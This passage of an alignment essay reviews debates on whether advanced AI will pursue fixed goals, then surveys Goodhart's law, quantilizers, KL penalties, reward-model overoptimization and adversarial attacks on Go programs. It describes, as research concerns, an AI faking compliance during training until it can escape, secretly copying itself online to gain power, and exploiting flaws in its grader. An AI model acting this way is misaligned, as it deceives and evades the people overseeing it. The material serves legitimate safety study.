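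Ruthenis was unsure whether the generator would be a fixed wrapper or would emerge from many interacting shards, and expected something more convoluted than either. This concedes much of what Foster was asking for. The revised argument gives a reason to expect general problem-solving ability, but an agent can have that ability without a fixed goal directing it.

They continued to disagree about how far training controls what the generator is for. Foster pointed out that an agent's own behaviour affects which rewards it receives. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a boat that accidentally circles and scores points learns to keep circling, so it seldom reaches the finish or gets the reward for finishing. Foster also imagined retraining MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, by rewarding it only when it sends its king out unprotected towards enemy pawns. MuZero has already learned to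 protect its king, so it would never make the move or receive the reward, and its behaviour would not change.

Ruthenis replied that these examples show how a habit survives but not how it becomes more sophisticated. Suppose a boat always circles once before winning its race, and training rewards only the win. The circling will persist, but if it changes at all, it will become shorter, so that it interferes less with winning. To make its circling more sophisticated, the boat would have to understand that it was in training and try harder to win after an especially good circle, so that the reward strengthened both. That would take very advanced abilities, which training would first have to build by rewarding something else.

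But general problem-solving isn't like circling. Foster had already argued that an agent can develop it for one aim and use it for another, as people do when they take skills from school to work. This seems right, and it limits what Ruthenis's reply can establish, because training can refine a planner that is useful for every goal the agent has, even if it never refines a skill that is useful only for an unrewarded goal.

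### What happens when an agent grows up

Another argument from Ruthenis doesn't require training to produce a wrapper mind directly. In the comments under *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, Ruthenis accepts that shards govern young agents, including most people most of the time, but argues that a mature agent will work out what its shards are for and pursue that instead.

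The example is value-child during a pandemic. His school goes online, and he moves to a tropical island to live with his grandmother, who bakes cakes and never disciplines him. The friends who used to distract him are gone, but he can hear the sea and put off the recorded lessons indefinitely. If he relied only on his habits, he might do no work until they slowly adapted. Instead, he can make working hard an explicit goal, predict which new things will distract him, and set himself rules for dealing with them.

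Foster saw nothing here that shards couldn't explain. Some influence the boy already had must have favoured making hard work his goal, and something has to keep the goal in his mind afterwards. Foster also asked how the boy would know what to maximize, since he has observed only that in certain settings he feels drawn to certain actions and thinks about how hard he is working. Ruthenis suggested that the boy might conclude that it is good to work as hard as possible, or harder than some minimum. If the minimum were six hours of study a day, he could still spend the evening on the beach, which he couldn't do if he wanted to study as much as possible. His experience at school may fit both conclusions, so an agent that works out its own values still has to choose between several ways of extending them.

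In another of Ruthenis's examples, someone who dislikes spiders agrees to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet. They don't picture the night in detail, so the dislike never influences the decision, and they wake up with a spider on their nose. If they had explicitly known "I don't want spiders", they could have checked the plan for spiders first. Foster replied that the check only produces the thought that the plan involves spiders, and that the person will still go unless the same dislike makes them reject the plan.

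#### Is the planner a separate part?

The two also disagree about how planning works. Ruthenis believes a general intelligence contains a search procedure that is much the same for every goal. This planner can use only what the agent's world model represents explicitly, so the agent must translate its habits and values into explicit statements before the planner can make full use of them. In a mature agent, the planner no longer runs only when the shards prompt it. Ruthenis admitted to assuming fairly strongly that the planner is separate, and thought the rest of the account followed naturally from that assumption.

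Foster thinks an agent plans by feeding its thoughts back into the machinery that produced them, with its shards influencing every step. A language model writes an essay in a similar way. It produces a word, adds it to the text it has read, and produces the next word from the result, without an additional module for planning the essay. On Foster's view, an agent has no neutral planner that could take over from its values.

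Quintin Pope made a similar point in reply to a short program a commenter posted under nostalgebraist's second post. The program repeatedly asks an oracle which action would lead to the most paperclips, then takes that action. Pope agreed that this would be a competent wrapper mind if the oracle already knew how to pursue any goal. But he doubted that anyone could easily train such an oracle, because a system trained to pursue many goals would by default have many goals, and replacing them all with one wouldn't be trivial.

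Neither side offered a measurement that would settle this. If researchers found a planner inside trained networks that worked the same way when they swapped its goal, Ruthenis's account would become much more plausible. That still wouldn't show that the agent would reduce its values to a single goal, because a separate planner could just as well pursue several.

#### Compiling many values into one

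Ruthenis expects the agent to make its values explicit and then combine them into a single utility function, which could have surprising results. A kind person with separate inclinations not to kill, to cheer people up and to be a good friend might decide that these all amount to utilitarianism, the view that one should produce the greatest total well-being. They might then do something terrible for the greater good. An AI whose values include keeping humans around might decide that this value really served some more abstract purpose that didn't require humans.

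Foster asked how many children with those inclinations abandon them when they grow up, and guessed that few do, even among people who enjoy philosophy. People may adopt utilitarianism outwardly and go on making nearly all their decisions as before. Ruthenis replied that such people don't take their ideologies seriously, and that a superintelligence would.

Pope described a middle course in a comment under *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*. Someone whose ordinary values give no guidance about which charity to support might consider adopting utilitarianism as a new value. Their old values motivate them to keep it from taking control, so they look for cases where it would conflict with those values. They then modify it, restrict it to certain questions, or reject it. Pope thinks this process is what people call moral philosophy, and that any learning system that can acquire values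 would probably do something similar. But he thinks sufficiently rational parts of a mind should eventually agree on a joint policy, which would make the whole mind act as if it had a utility function.

A utility function has to rank every pair of outcomes, and according to Foster, a mature agent's many overlapping goals don't supply such a ranking. Someone who values both their family and their work may have no answer to how many cancelled dinners a discovery is worth, and may not want one. This is a good argument against expecting a compiled utility function. It is weaker against wrapper minds as nostalgebraist defined them, because that definition requires preferences to be fixed but not necessarily consistent.

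Foster also argued that compiling its values would be a strange way for an agent to satisfy them. A person who values time with their family wouldn't first spend years ranking every possible state of the world by how good it was for family life. A mistake in the ranking could be disastrous once a powerful optimizer acted on it, and the agent would have as much reason to fear this as human designers do. If the agent needed help, it could copy itself, either exactly or with some further training. An exact copy would already have the agent's values, so the agent wouldn't have to write them down correctly.

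Ruthenis agreed that compiling values would be hard and dangerous for a young AI, but thought it should be relatively easy for a strongly superintelligent one, which would then have no reason to hold back if being a wrapper mind was more effective. The AI wouldn't need to rewrite its code, since it could consciously adopt a new philosophy, as people do. So Foster's argument about copying gives an agent a good reason to delay compiling its values, but whether it is a reason never to do so depends on how much the agent would gain.

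### Agents that want to stop changing

A fixed goal could keep an agent from working against itself. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, compared an agent whose goals keep changing to a group of agents fighting over resources. In his example, Alice turns into a werewolf with very different goals at every full moon. Human Alice will want to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Otherwise, one of them might keep turning on a switch that the other keeps turning off, which wastes effort for both. They might do better to become a single new agent that pursues a compromise. Each would prefer a stable goal, even though they disagree about which one.

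Bensinger's argument gives an agent a reason to prevent changes that it expects to regret, but an agent can do that and still let its goals develop in other ways. The werewolf example makes the argument look more general than it is, because human Alice and the werewolf want incompatible things and neither learns anything from the other. The eight-year-old who loves spaceships has no such conflict with the physicist they become by thirty, and nostalgebraist notes that people often welcome changes like this.

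Jacob Pfau, another commenter, thought it consistent to believe that the first AI systems to transform the world probably won't have a single ultimate goal but that sufficiently advanced ones will. Nostalgebraist's evidence from humans and current models applies mostly to the first systems, and Bensinger's argument applies mostly to the later ones.

Nesov agrees that human values don't have the character of a wrapper mind's goal, and he expects the same of sufficiently human-like AGIs. But he thinks that humans or such AGIs would do well to build wrapper minds eventually, to manage the universe, and that never building one would be "not impossible, merely impossibly sad". His reason is *astronomical waste*, the enormous value that a civilization loses by leaving most of the universe's resources unused or by using them badly.

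Nesov thinks the crucial question for AI risk is whether AGIs that aren't wrapper minds and don't share human values will inevitably build or become wrapper minds. Nostalgebraist's account of how human values work doesn't answer this. An AGI could be as changeable and conflicted as a person and still decide that a fixed optimizer would manage distant galaxies better than it could.

The grader argument has some force here because an AGI that builds a wrapper mind has to specify a goal that will still be right after a far more powerful search has acted on it. A cautious AGI might therefore wait, or choose a goal that allows further reflection. Nesov suggests that a wrapper mind's fixed goal could be to carry out whatever a living civilization would decide after long thought. But Turner's argument doesn't show that every builder would be cautious, or that a superintelligent one would fail.

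A commenter called interstice questioned whether efficient management requires a wrapper mind. A civilization of human-like AGIs could bargain and end up acting as though it were pursuing one goal. Building it might be safer than building the equivalent wrapper mind directly, because a small error in the wrapper mind's utility function could destroy everything of value, while AGIs with a small design error might still reach a decent bargain. If this is right, Nesov's argument about waste supports large-scale coordination but not necessarily a fixed goal built into one agent.

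### Dangerous to whom?

Much of the case against wrapper minds is about how terrible they would be. Nostalgebraist argues that a powerful optimizer with no checks on it will push the world to extremes that suit its goal exactly and almost nobody else's. Even someone who shares most of its preferences would suffer wherever the two differed. When Foster expressed similar views, Ruthenis replied that such arguments judge a wrapper mind by the aims of someone outside it. If a slightly wrong goal leads to ruin, that is because the agent pursues it so effectively, so the danger is evidence of a wrapper mind's power and doesn't stop one from forming.

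Ruthenis thinks a training process would run into this danger. Part of a system of shards starts to form a coherent picture of what the shards aim at and to pursue that directly. Training strengthens this part because it gets good results. Eventually it becomes capable enough to realize that its goal differs from what training rewards, and it behaves as training rewards until it can escape. A training algorithm can't foresee this and stop, as a human designer might.

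This rejoinder works well against anyone who infers that wrapper minds won't arise because they would be disastrous. It gives less support to the prediction that they will arise. The power of a finished wrapper mind doesn't show that small changes, each rewarded when it happens, would lead to one. To show that, Ruthenis relies on the claim that a partly formed wrapper already outperforms the shards around it, which Foster disputes.

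The rejoinder that danger is no obstacle also applies better to training than to an agent that compiles its own values. Such an agent is the designer, and its own values are at risk. If it can foresee that a slightly wrong utility function would destroy what it cares about, it has a reason not to proceed. Ruthenis would instead have to argue that a superintelligence could get the function right.

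### Would a rival that used argmax win?

Foster wrote the mock error message from a program grading every possible plan, and used it to argue that a reflective agent would abandon argmax. Dai worried that such an agent would then lose to an equally well-equipped rival that kept using argmax.

Another commenter thought that neither side should be discussing argmax, because no useful AGI will use it. An AI's predictions about the distant future are very uncertain, so choosing the plan with the highest estimate mostly selects for errors. The commenter proposed something closer to *softmax*, which chooses each plan with a probability that rises with its score:

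P(plan i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / sum over plans j of exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of plan i, and T sets how much randomness the agent allows. When T is very small, the rule is almost the same as argmax.

Dai didn't see how this would change the standard worries. Suppose an AI with a flawed utility function can only obey or ignore an order to shut down, and its expected utility is higher by 20 times T if it ignores the order. It will obey with a probability of about two in a billion. The commenter replied that uncertainty about the far future would make small flaws in a utility function matter less as plans got longer, because keeping one's options open and gaining influence would then serve almost any goal. Dai still didn't see why the argument about argmax shouldn't apply to softmax too.

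Foster and Dai could both be largely right, because Foster asks what an agent would do if it judged its methods by its own goals, while Dai asks which agent would end up with the resources. A rival that searched every plan would choose one that fooled its evaluator, such as covering a blackboard with runes, which wouldn't help it compete. But a rival that searched somewhat more widely than its competitors might find better plans well before disastrous ones. Competition could therefore push developers towards wider search without ever making argmax a winning method.

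We can't conclude much about wrapper minds from either answer. A wrapper mind that wants diamonds can abandon argmax for the reason Foster gives, or widen its search under competition for the reason Dai gives, and keep the same goal in both cases.

### Scheming without a fixed goal

Steven Byrnes took up a related question about training in *Self-dialogue* (2025), which he wrote as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. He concluded that what he calls *behaviourist* rewards lead to AGIs that scheme. These rewards depend on what an AI does and what happens in the world, but not on what the AI is thinking. In a version about a fifth as long, *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, he considers eight optimistic replies and rejects them all.

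His usual example is an AI in a laboratory that would love to copy itself secretly onto the internet if it could get away with it. The copy would then gather as much money and power as possible, to use for whatever the original AI is motivated to do. That motivation need not be a single goal or stay the same. The commenter TekhneMakre had made a similar point to nostalgebraist in 2022, that a mind that keeps changing what it wants will still tend to seek things that are useful for almost any goal, such as money and power.

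This matters for nostalgebraist's reason for asking about wrapper minds. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the answer makes the difference between an "inevitable world-ending nightmare" and a future where humans are merely no longer the dominant species. If Byrnes is right, an AI could scheme against its makers without having a wrapper.

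## How much harm does a wider search do?

Picking the best-looking of three plans rarely ends badly, but Turner and Baker expect that picking the best-looking of all possible plans almost always would. How fast the risk grows as the search widens depends on the kind of errors the grader makes, and the mathematics behind this part of the dispute is fairly simple.

### The optimizer's curse in numbers

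Smith and Winkler gave a short proof that the top-rated option tends to disappoint, even if every estimate is right on average. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is really best. Option i has at least as high an estimate as j and at most as high a true value, so

estimate(i) − true value(i) ≥ estimate(j) − true value(j)

The right-hand side averages zero, because the estimates have no effect on which option is really best. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if the estimates ever rank the wrong option first.

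Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes figures for options whose true values are all 0 and whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1. With three options, the one with the highest estimate is overestimated by about 0.85 on average, and with 30 options, by about 2. This overestimate shrinks as the true values get further apart, a result that still held after Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of a simulation error in their paper.

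An option can be disappointing and still be a good choice. Suppose that each plan's true value V and the grader's error X are independent, and that both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is S = V + X. For a plan with score s, the probability density of a true value v is proportional to

exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(s − v)²/2)

This expression is symmetric around v = s/2, so half of any score is true value on average and the other half is error.

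The best score averages about 2.2 among 10 plans, 4.6 among 1,000 and 6.9 among a million. The true value of the winning plan averages half of that, or about 1.1, 2.3 and 3.4. The gap between score and true value grows as the search widens, but the agent also ends up with better plans. With a perfect grader, it would have found plans worth 1.5, 3.2 and 4.9, so the errors reduce the value the agent gets by about 30%, however widely it searches. If all graders were like this, Turner and Baker's conclusion would be false.

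### Stumbling and seeking

Now suppose that one plan in a million is a trick, like evaluation-child's runes on the blackboard, with a score of 100 and a true value of 0. A trick outscores every ordinary plan, so the agent chooses one whenever it considers one. If the agent considers n random plans, the chance that it chooses a trick is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

| Plans considered | Average true value of the winner if there were no trick | Chance of meeting the trick | Average true value with the trick |
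|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.001% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.1% | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 10% | 2.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 63% | 1.3 |

The average true value rises until the agent considers a little over 50,000 plans and then falls towards zero. Recent theory suggests that this shape is common. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly general conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as selection by a flawed score gets stronger. Their result covers *best-of-n*, which draws n samples and keeps the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a worked example with only five possible outputs. As n increases, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10.

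The table assumes the agent's ideas are a random sample of the possible plans. Let r be the probability that the agent's next idea is the trick. For random search, r is one in a million. An agent that wants a high score and has worked out how the grader computes it can have an r close to 1. Even with r = 1/10, it has a 65% chance of finding the trick within ten ideas, which is about the same chance that random search has within a million ideas.

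An agent stumbles on a trick if tricks appear among its ideas no more often than they would by chance. It seeks tricks if it uses its knowledge of the grader to make them more frequent. Limiting the number of plans a grader-optimizer considers gives little protection, because the danger comes from the high proportion of tricks among those plans (r). In exhaustive search, the danger comes from the enormous number of plans considered (n).

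Researchers often discuss both dangers under the name *Goodhart's law*, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens. The half of each score that is error is an example of the "regressional" kind. Manheim commented under Turner and Baker's essay that grader optimization is the "adversarial" kind.

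### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as evidence about a plan's value. The agent starts with a prior distribution (its beliefs about how good plans tend to be) and a description of how large the grader's errors tend to be. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate each plan's expected true value and ranks the plans by that value.

In the normal example, the correction halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the same plan with the highest score. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose plan A scores 5 with an error variance of 1, and plan B scores 6 with an error variance of 9. If true values have mean 0 and variance 1, the correction divides each score by (1 + error variance), so A gets 2.5 and B gets 0.6.

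A commenter under Muehlhauser's post gave a similar example with boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label of 50, while nine others have very unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. Each of the nine contains 45 coins. Someone who picks the box with the highest label gets five fewer coins than someone who allows for the noise and picks the box labeled 50.

The correction can handle the trick if the agent models its errors correctly. An agent that knows about tricks will put the expected value of a plan that scores 100 at about 0, because ordinary plans almost never score that high. But an agent that assumes all errors are normally distributed will halve the score to 50 and choose the trick anyway. Turner and Baker quote Arbital's warning that a search over a very wide space will find any large flaw in the prior or in the error estimates. The correction is therefore most useful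 for familiar plans, where the agent can check how wrong its past scores were, and least useful for the strange plans that Turner and Baker have in mind.

### Why the tail of the error distribution matters

The trick is a crude example of a *heavy-tailed* error, one whose chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. For instance, if that chance is 1/x³, the error will exceed 100 one time in a million. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, worked out how the tails determine what an agent gets by selecting for a very high score.

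Suppose a plan scores 10, which is the sum of its true value and the grader's error. If both are normally distributed, the probability density of a value x falls off as exp(−x²/2). A true value of 5 and an error of 5 have a combined density proportional to exp(−25), while a true value of 0 and an error of 10 give exp(−50), so the even split is about 70 billion times more likely. If the densities fall off as exp(−√x) instead, the even split gives exp(−4.5) and the uneven one gives exp(−3.2), so the uneven split is nearly four times more likely. In that case, a very high score usually comes almost entirely from the true value or almost entirely from the error. If the error has the heavier tail, a very high score nearly always comes from the error.

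Thomas and Kwa's main theorem assumes that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean. The error must be *subexponential*, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, and its tail must be heavier than V's by more than a linear factor. Then

E[V given V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

So selecting for an extremely high score is eventually no better than picking a plan at random, although mild selection may help. This is called *catastrophic Goodhart*. A companion result shows that if the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit as t increases, whatever the shape of V's tail.

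A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* fairly objected to calling an outcome "catastrophic" when it is only as bad as not optimizing. If error and true value are independent, selecting for a high score never makes the expected result worse than a random choice. The theorem supports Turner and Baker's claim that an exhaustive search can fail to make diamonds, but it gives no reason to expect the resulting plan to be worse than an average one.

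### When errors go with bad plans

The result can be worse than random if the errors depend on how good the plans are. Suppose half of all plans are worth +1 and the grader scores them perfectly. The other half are worth −1, and the grader's error is +10 or −10 with equal probability. Its scores are correct on average for both kinds of plan, but the good plans score 1 and the bad ones score either 9 or −11, so the top-scoring plans are all bad.

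*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the error is independent of the true value. If both are normally distributed and the true value varies more, selecting for a high score raises the true value without limit, even if the two are correlated. The paper also gives an example in which high errors tend to go with low true values. The true value averages 1 for a random plan and can't fall below 0, while the error has a heavy tail. As selection gets stronger, the expected true value falls to 0. In one version, it is about 0.0025 for plans that score above 20. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so in this example the relationship between errors and true values matters more than how heavy the tail is.

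One common reason for such a relationship is that resources are limited. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, considers someone who values happiness x and beauty y equally but measures only happiness. They can reach any combination of non-negative amounts with

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Maximizing happiness alone leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. Someone who began with 3 of each goes from a total of 6 to 4.25 and is worse off, while someone who began with 2 of each goes from 4 to 4.25 and is slightly better off. Neth uses the example to criticize a well-known theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The theorem shows that optimizing an incomplete measure becomes arbitrarily harmful if the neglected features can fall far enough, but sometimes they can't fall that far.

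A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post doubted that independent noise is a good model of the errors that worry alignment researchers. An expert can usually tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one, but this ability breaks down completely if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Thomas and Kwa also list independence among the strong assumptions of their model. The distribution of a grader's scores is therefore not enough to show whether the grader is safe to optimize. *Whether or Where?*, a paper from October 2026, checks whether the highest-scoring options are the best ones. This check requires labelled outcomes, which designers are least likely to have for plans that nobody has tried.

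### Satisficing and quantilizing

A *satisficer* accepts any plan whose score passes a threshold, instead of choosing the top-scoring plan. Suppose that, in the earlier example with a trick, it picks at random from all the plans that pass. With a threshold of 4.6, the plans it picks have an average true value of about 2.5, and about one in 570 is a trick, even if it has examined every possible plan. With a threshold of 6.9, about 65% of the passing plans are tricks. Satisficing can therefore make an exhaustive search safe, but only if good plans greatly outnumber tricks above the threshold. Turner and Baker doubt they would, and suspect many passing plans would involve building a malign superintelligence.

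MIRI's announcement *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015) mentions another problem, that a satisficer might build a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to pass a threshold. It presents Jessica Taylor's alternative, the *quantilizer*. A quantilizer needs a base distribution D over actions, for example one that weights each action by how likely a person is to take it. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random, in proportion to D, from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D:

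Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If c(a) is a hidden cost that is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under D

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. In the example with the trick, picking from the top 0.1% gives an average true value of about 2.4 and a 0.1% chance of choosing a trick. Best-of-n with n = 1,000 does about as well, because it can't make any action more than 1,000 times as likely.

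Carey (2019) explains in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that no strategy has a better worst case than quantilization when the score may greatly overrate actions but can underrate them only by a limited amount, and the designers know only that the base distribution does acceptably well on whatever the score leaves out. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee.

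Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the stated reward was misleading. In one, a pinball game, a player could score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers beat agents that maximized the stated reward on all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation on only one and did somewhat worse on the other two.

The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. If the agent picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. Turner and Baker ask which base distribution and threshold would give mostly real diamonds, and doubt that a suitable threshold exists if the base distribution treats all plans as equally likely. A researcher at Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, says that how to train a quantilizer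 at all is an open problem.

### A penalty for moving away from ordinary behaviour

Developers of language models often use a different restraint. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and training then adjusts the language model to get high predicted rewards. To limit the effect of the reward model's errors, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty uses the *KL divergence*, which measures how far a distribution q is from a base distribution p:

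KL(q, p) = sum over x of q(x) × log(q(x)/p(x))

Training aims to maximize the expected score minus β times this divergence, and the best distribution is

q(x) proportional to p(x) × exp(score(x)/β)

The model still samples its answers, but high-scoring ones become more likely. A small β lets the model move further from the base distribution. This is the softmax rule with a prior added.

In the example with normal errors and no trick, this rule gives an average true value of 1/β, so β = 0.5 gives 2. With the trick included, the model picks it almost every time, because the trick's weight is 0.000001 × exp(200) and the total weight of everything else is only about exp(4). Even with β = 5, where ordinary plans would give an average true value of only 0.2, the model picks the trick more than 99% of the time. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so it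 treats a score of 100 no differently from a score of 8. Capping all scores at 7 would also help, reducing the trick's share to about 2% with β = 0.5.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target reward and any limit on KL divergence from the base model, however small, some model reaches the target within the limit. When the heavy tail comes from error and the true value is light-tailed, such models can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model.

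The proof works by making extreme rewards slightly more common. If a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³, raising the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of only 0.15. Giving rewards above a million a 1-in-100,000 chance also adds about 15, and the divergence falls to 0.0003. If the reward were standard normal, giving rewards above 1,000 a 1% chance would require a divergence of about 5,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the best model grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

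They point out that training may not find the useless models, since those are only one family of high-scoring models. They also tested two open reward models, mainly by scoring 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 written by a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. A deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to exploit, but it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. They suspect that the errors in other reward models depend on true quality, because experiments on those models have found that too much optimization lowers it.

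A stricter penalty can prevent a model from exploiting heavy tails while incurring only a small penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL divergence with the *Rényi divergence*, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs more heavily. In the example above, the order-2 Rényi divergence is about 11.5 for rewards over 1,000 and 18.4 for rewards over a million, so the more extreme manipulation now receives a larger penalty. They prove that limiting this divergence also limits the reward for a broad class of heavy tails, though not for power laws like 1/x³. This protects against runaway scores, but a model with a modest score can still be bad if the errors favour bad outputs.

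### Is sampling argmax in disguise?

Several commenters under Turner and Baker's first essay debated whether sampling avoids the problems of argmax. One compared human planning to an image generator that starts from a model of plausible pictures and adjusts it towards a description. A planner like this produces plausible plans that are likely to work. If it dropped the model of what is plausible and only maximized the score, it would produce nonsense. Charles Foster agreed, and said that sampling and maximizing are very different pieces of code that produce very different outputs.

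Another commenter replied that sampling from a conditional distribution is basically the same as argmax with a penalty for departing from the usual behaviour. They based this on the KL formula above, in which the reweighted distribution solves a maximization problem. They conceded that the match isn't exact, because conditioning on a fact rules some options out completely, while the formula only makes them less likely.

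The counterexample was a 600-token essay praising a company, written by the language model GPT-3 (a token is a word or part of a word). Sampling from the model should give a reasonable essay. Searching for the most probable continuation would tend to give "good good good good" for 600 tokens. Suppose each token of a natural essay has a probability of 1/10, so any particular natural essay has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Suppose also that the model starts repeating "good" with a probability of only 10⁻²⁰, but then continues with a probability of 0.9 per token. The repetitive text then has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸, far more than any single natural essay. Sampling would still almost never produce it, because there are so many natural essays.

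A reply identified the mistake in the claimed equivalence. The KL penalty applies to a whole distribution and can't be turned into a separate penalty for each text. The best distribution spreads its probability over many good essays, while an argmax over single essays picks only one. After a private discussion with the commenter who had proposed the equivalence, Foster accepted that conditioning solves a maximization problem over distributions, but he denied that this makes drawing a sample equivalent to finding the best sample.

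*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) gives an exact form of the part they agreed on, for policies that imitate only successful attempts. When a policy is instead conditioned on a stand-in for true success, the improvement depends on how strongly the choice of action affects the stand-in, multiplied by the correlation between actions' advantages under the stand-in and under true success. If the correlation is negative, imitating apparent success makes the policy worse, so sampling instead of taking the argmax doesn't guarantee safety.

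Foster's opponent also argued that the important cases are when an agent conditions on something extremely unlikely, such as a plan far better than any human has made. Foster expected this mostly to produce nonsense, because of the optimizer's curse, while his opponent thought a more capable AI might produce plans with large effects on the world. The satisficer with a threshold of 6.9 shows why the rarity matters, since most of what it samples from is tricks even though it only samples.

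Sampling, quantilizing and KL penalties all keep an agent near a base distribution, so how well they work depends on how common tricks are in that distribution. One commenter pointed out that something has to produce the distribution, and that updating it according to which plans worked could bring the original problem back. If a grader-optimizer supplies the plans and one in ten is a trick with a top score, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% will pick only tricks.

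## Can a grader withstand an agent that optimizes against it?

Researchers have measured how common tricks are in real graders and how easily an optimizer finds them. The graders they studied are reward models, Go programs, language models that mark answers, and programs that check mathematical proofs. Depending on the study, the optimizer is a training process that adjusts a model towards higher scores, a search procedure that tries many options and keeps the best, or an agent that reasons about how its grader works. Turner and Baker's argument is about agents that reason about their graders, but most of the evidence comes from training and search.

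### Optimizing against a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a language model gets increasingly high scores from an imperfect reward model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They used reinforcement learning, a training process, and best-of-n, a search procedure, neither of which involves reasoning about how the proxy works.

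With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original one. The gold scores fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Roughly, α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gains. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000.

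They also point out that independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, so the proxies must have had a more harmful kind of error.

Larger proxies did better, and α and β followed a smooth, roughly logarithmic trend with size. Nothing in the trend suggests a size at which a proxy suddenly becomes safe to optimize. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the scaling law. Its gold model had 70 billion parameters and its proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and the new law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

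When Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores hardly changed. This seems to conflict with Turner and Baker, who expect a more capable actor to exploit its grader more, but neither language model was searching for the proxy's errors. The training algorithm or the selection rule did the optimizing, and a larger language model gave it no more information about the grader.

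The same pattern can appear without a separate grader. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on comparisons between answers, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are used to measure quality. This supports Shah's point that training can go wrong whether or not the designers want an agent that aims for a grader's marks.

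### Superhuman Go programs

A reward model with a few billion parameters is a fairly weak grader, so a much more capable one might withstand an agent that optimizes against it. Go programs are a good test of this. They contain a grader, a neural network that estimates how good a position is, and they play far better than any human. They are also built to beat opponents, who can only make legal moves.

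Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that beat KataGo, a leading open-source program, in more than 97% of games. Although the adversary didn't play Go well, it won by leading KataGo into positions that KataGo badly misjudged, usually ones in which a group of stones formed a ring. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently.

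The optimizer was a training process combined with search. The adversary played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict the replies to its moves. Because it optimized with a model of its opponent, it is closer to evaluation-child than best-of-n is, although it did not reason in words about why KataGo made mistakes.

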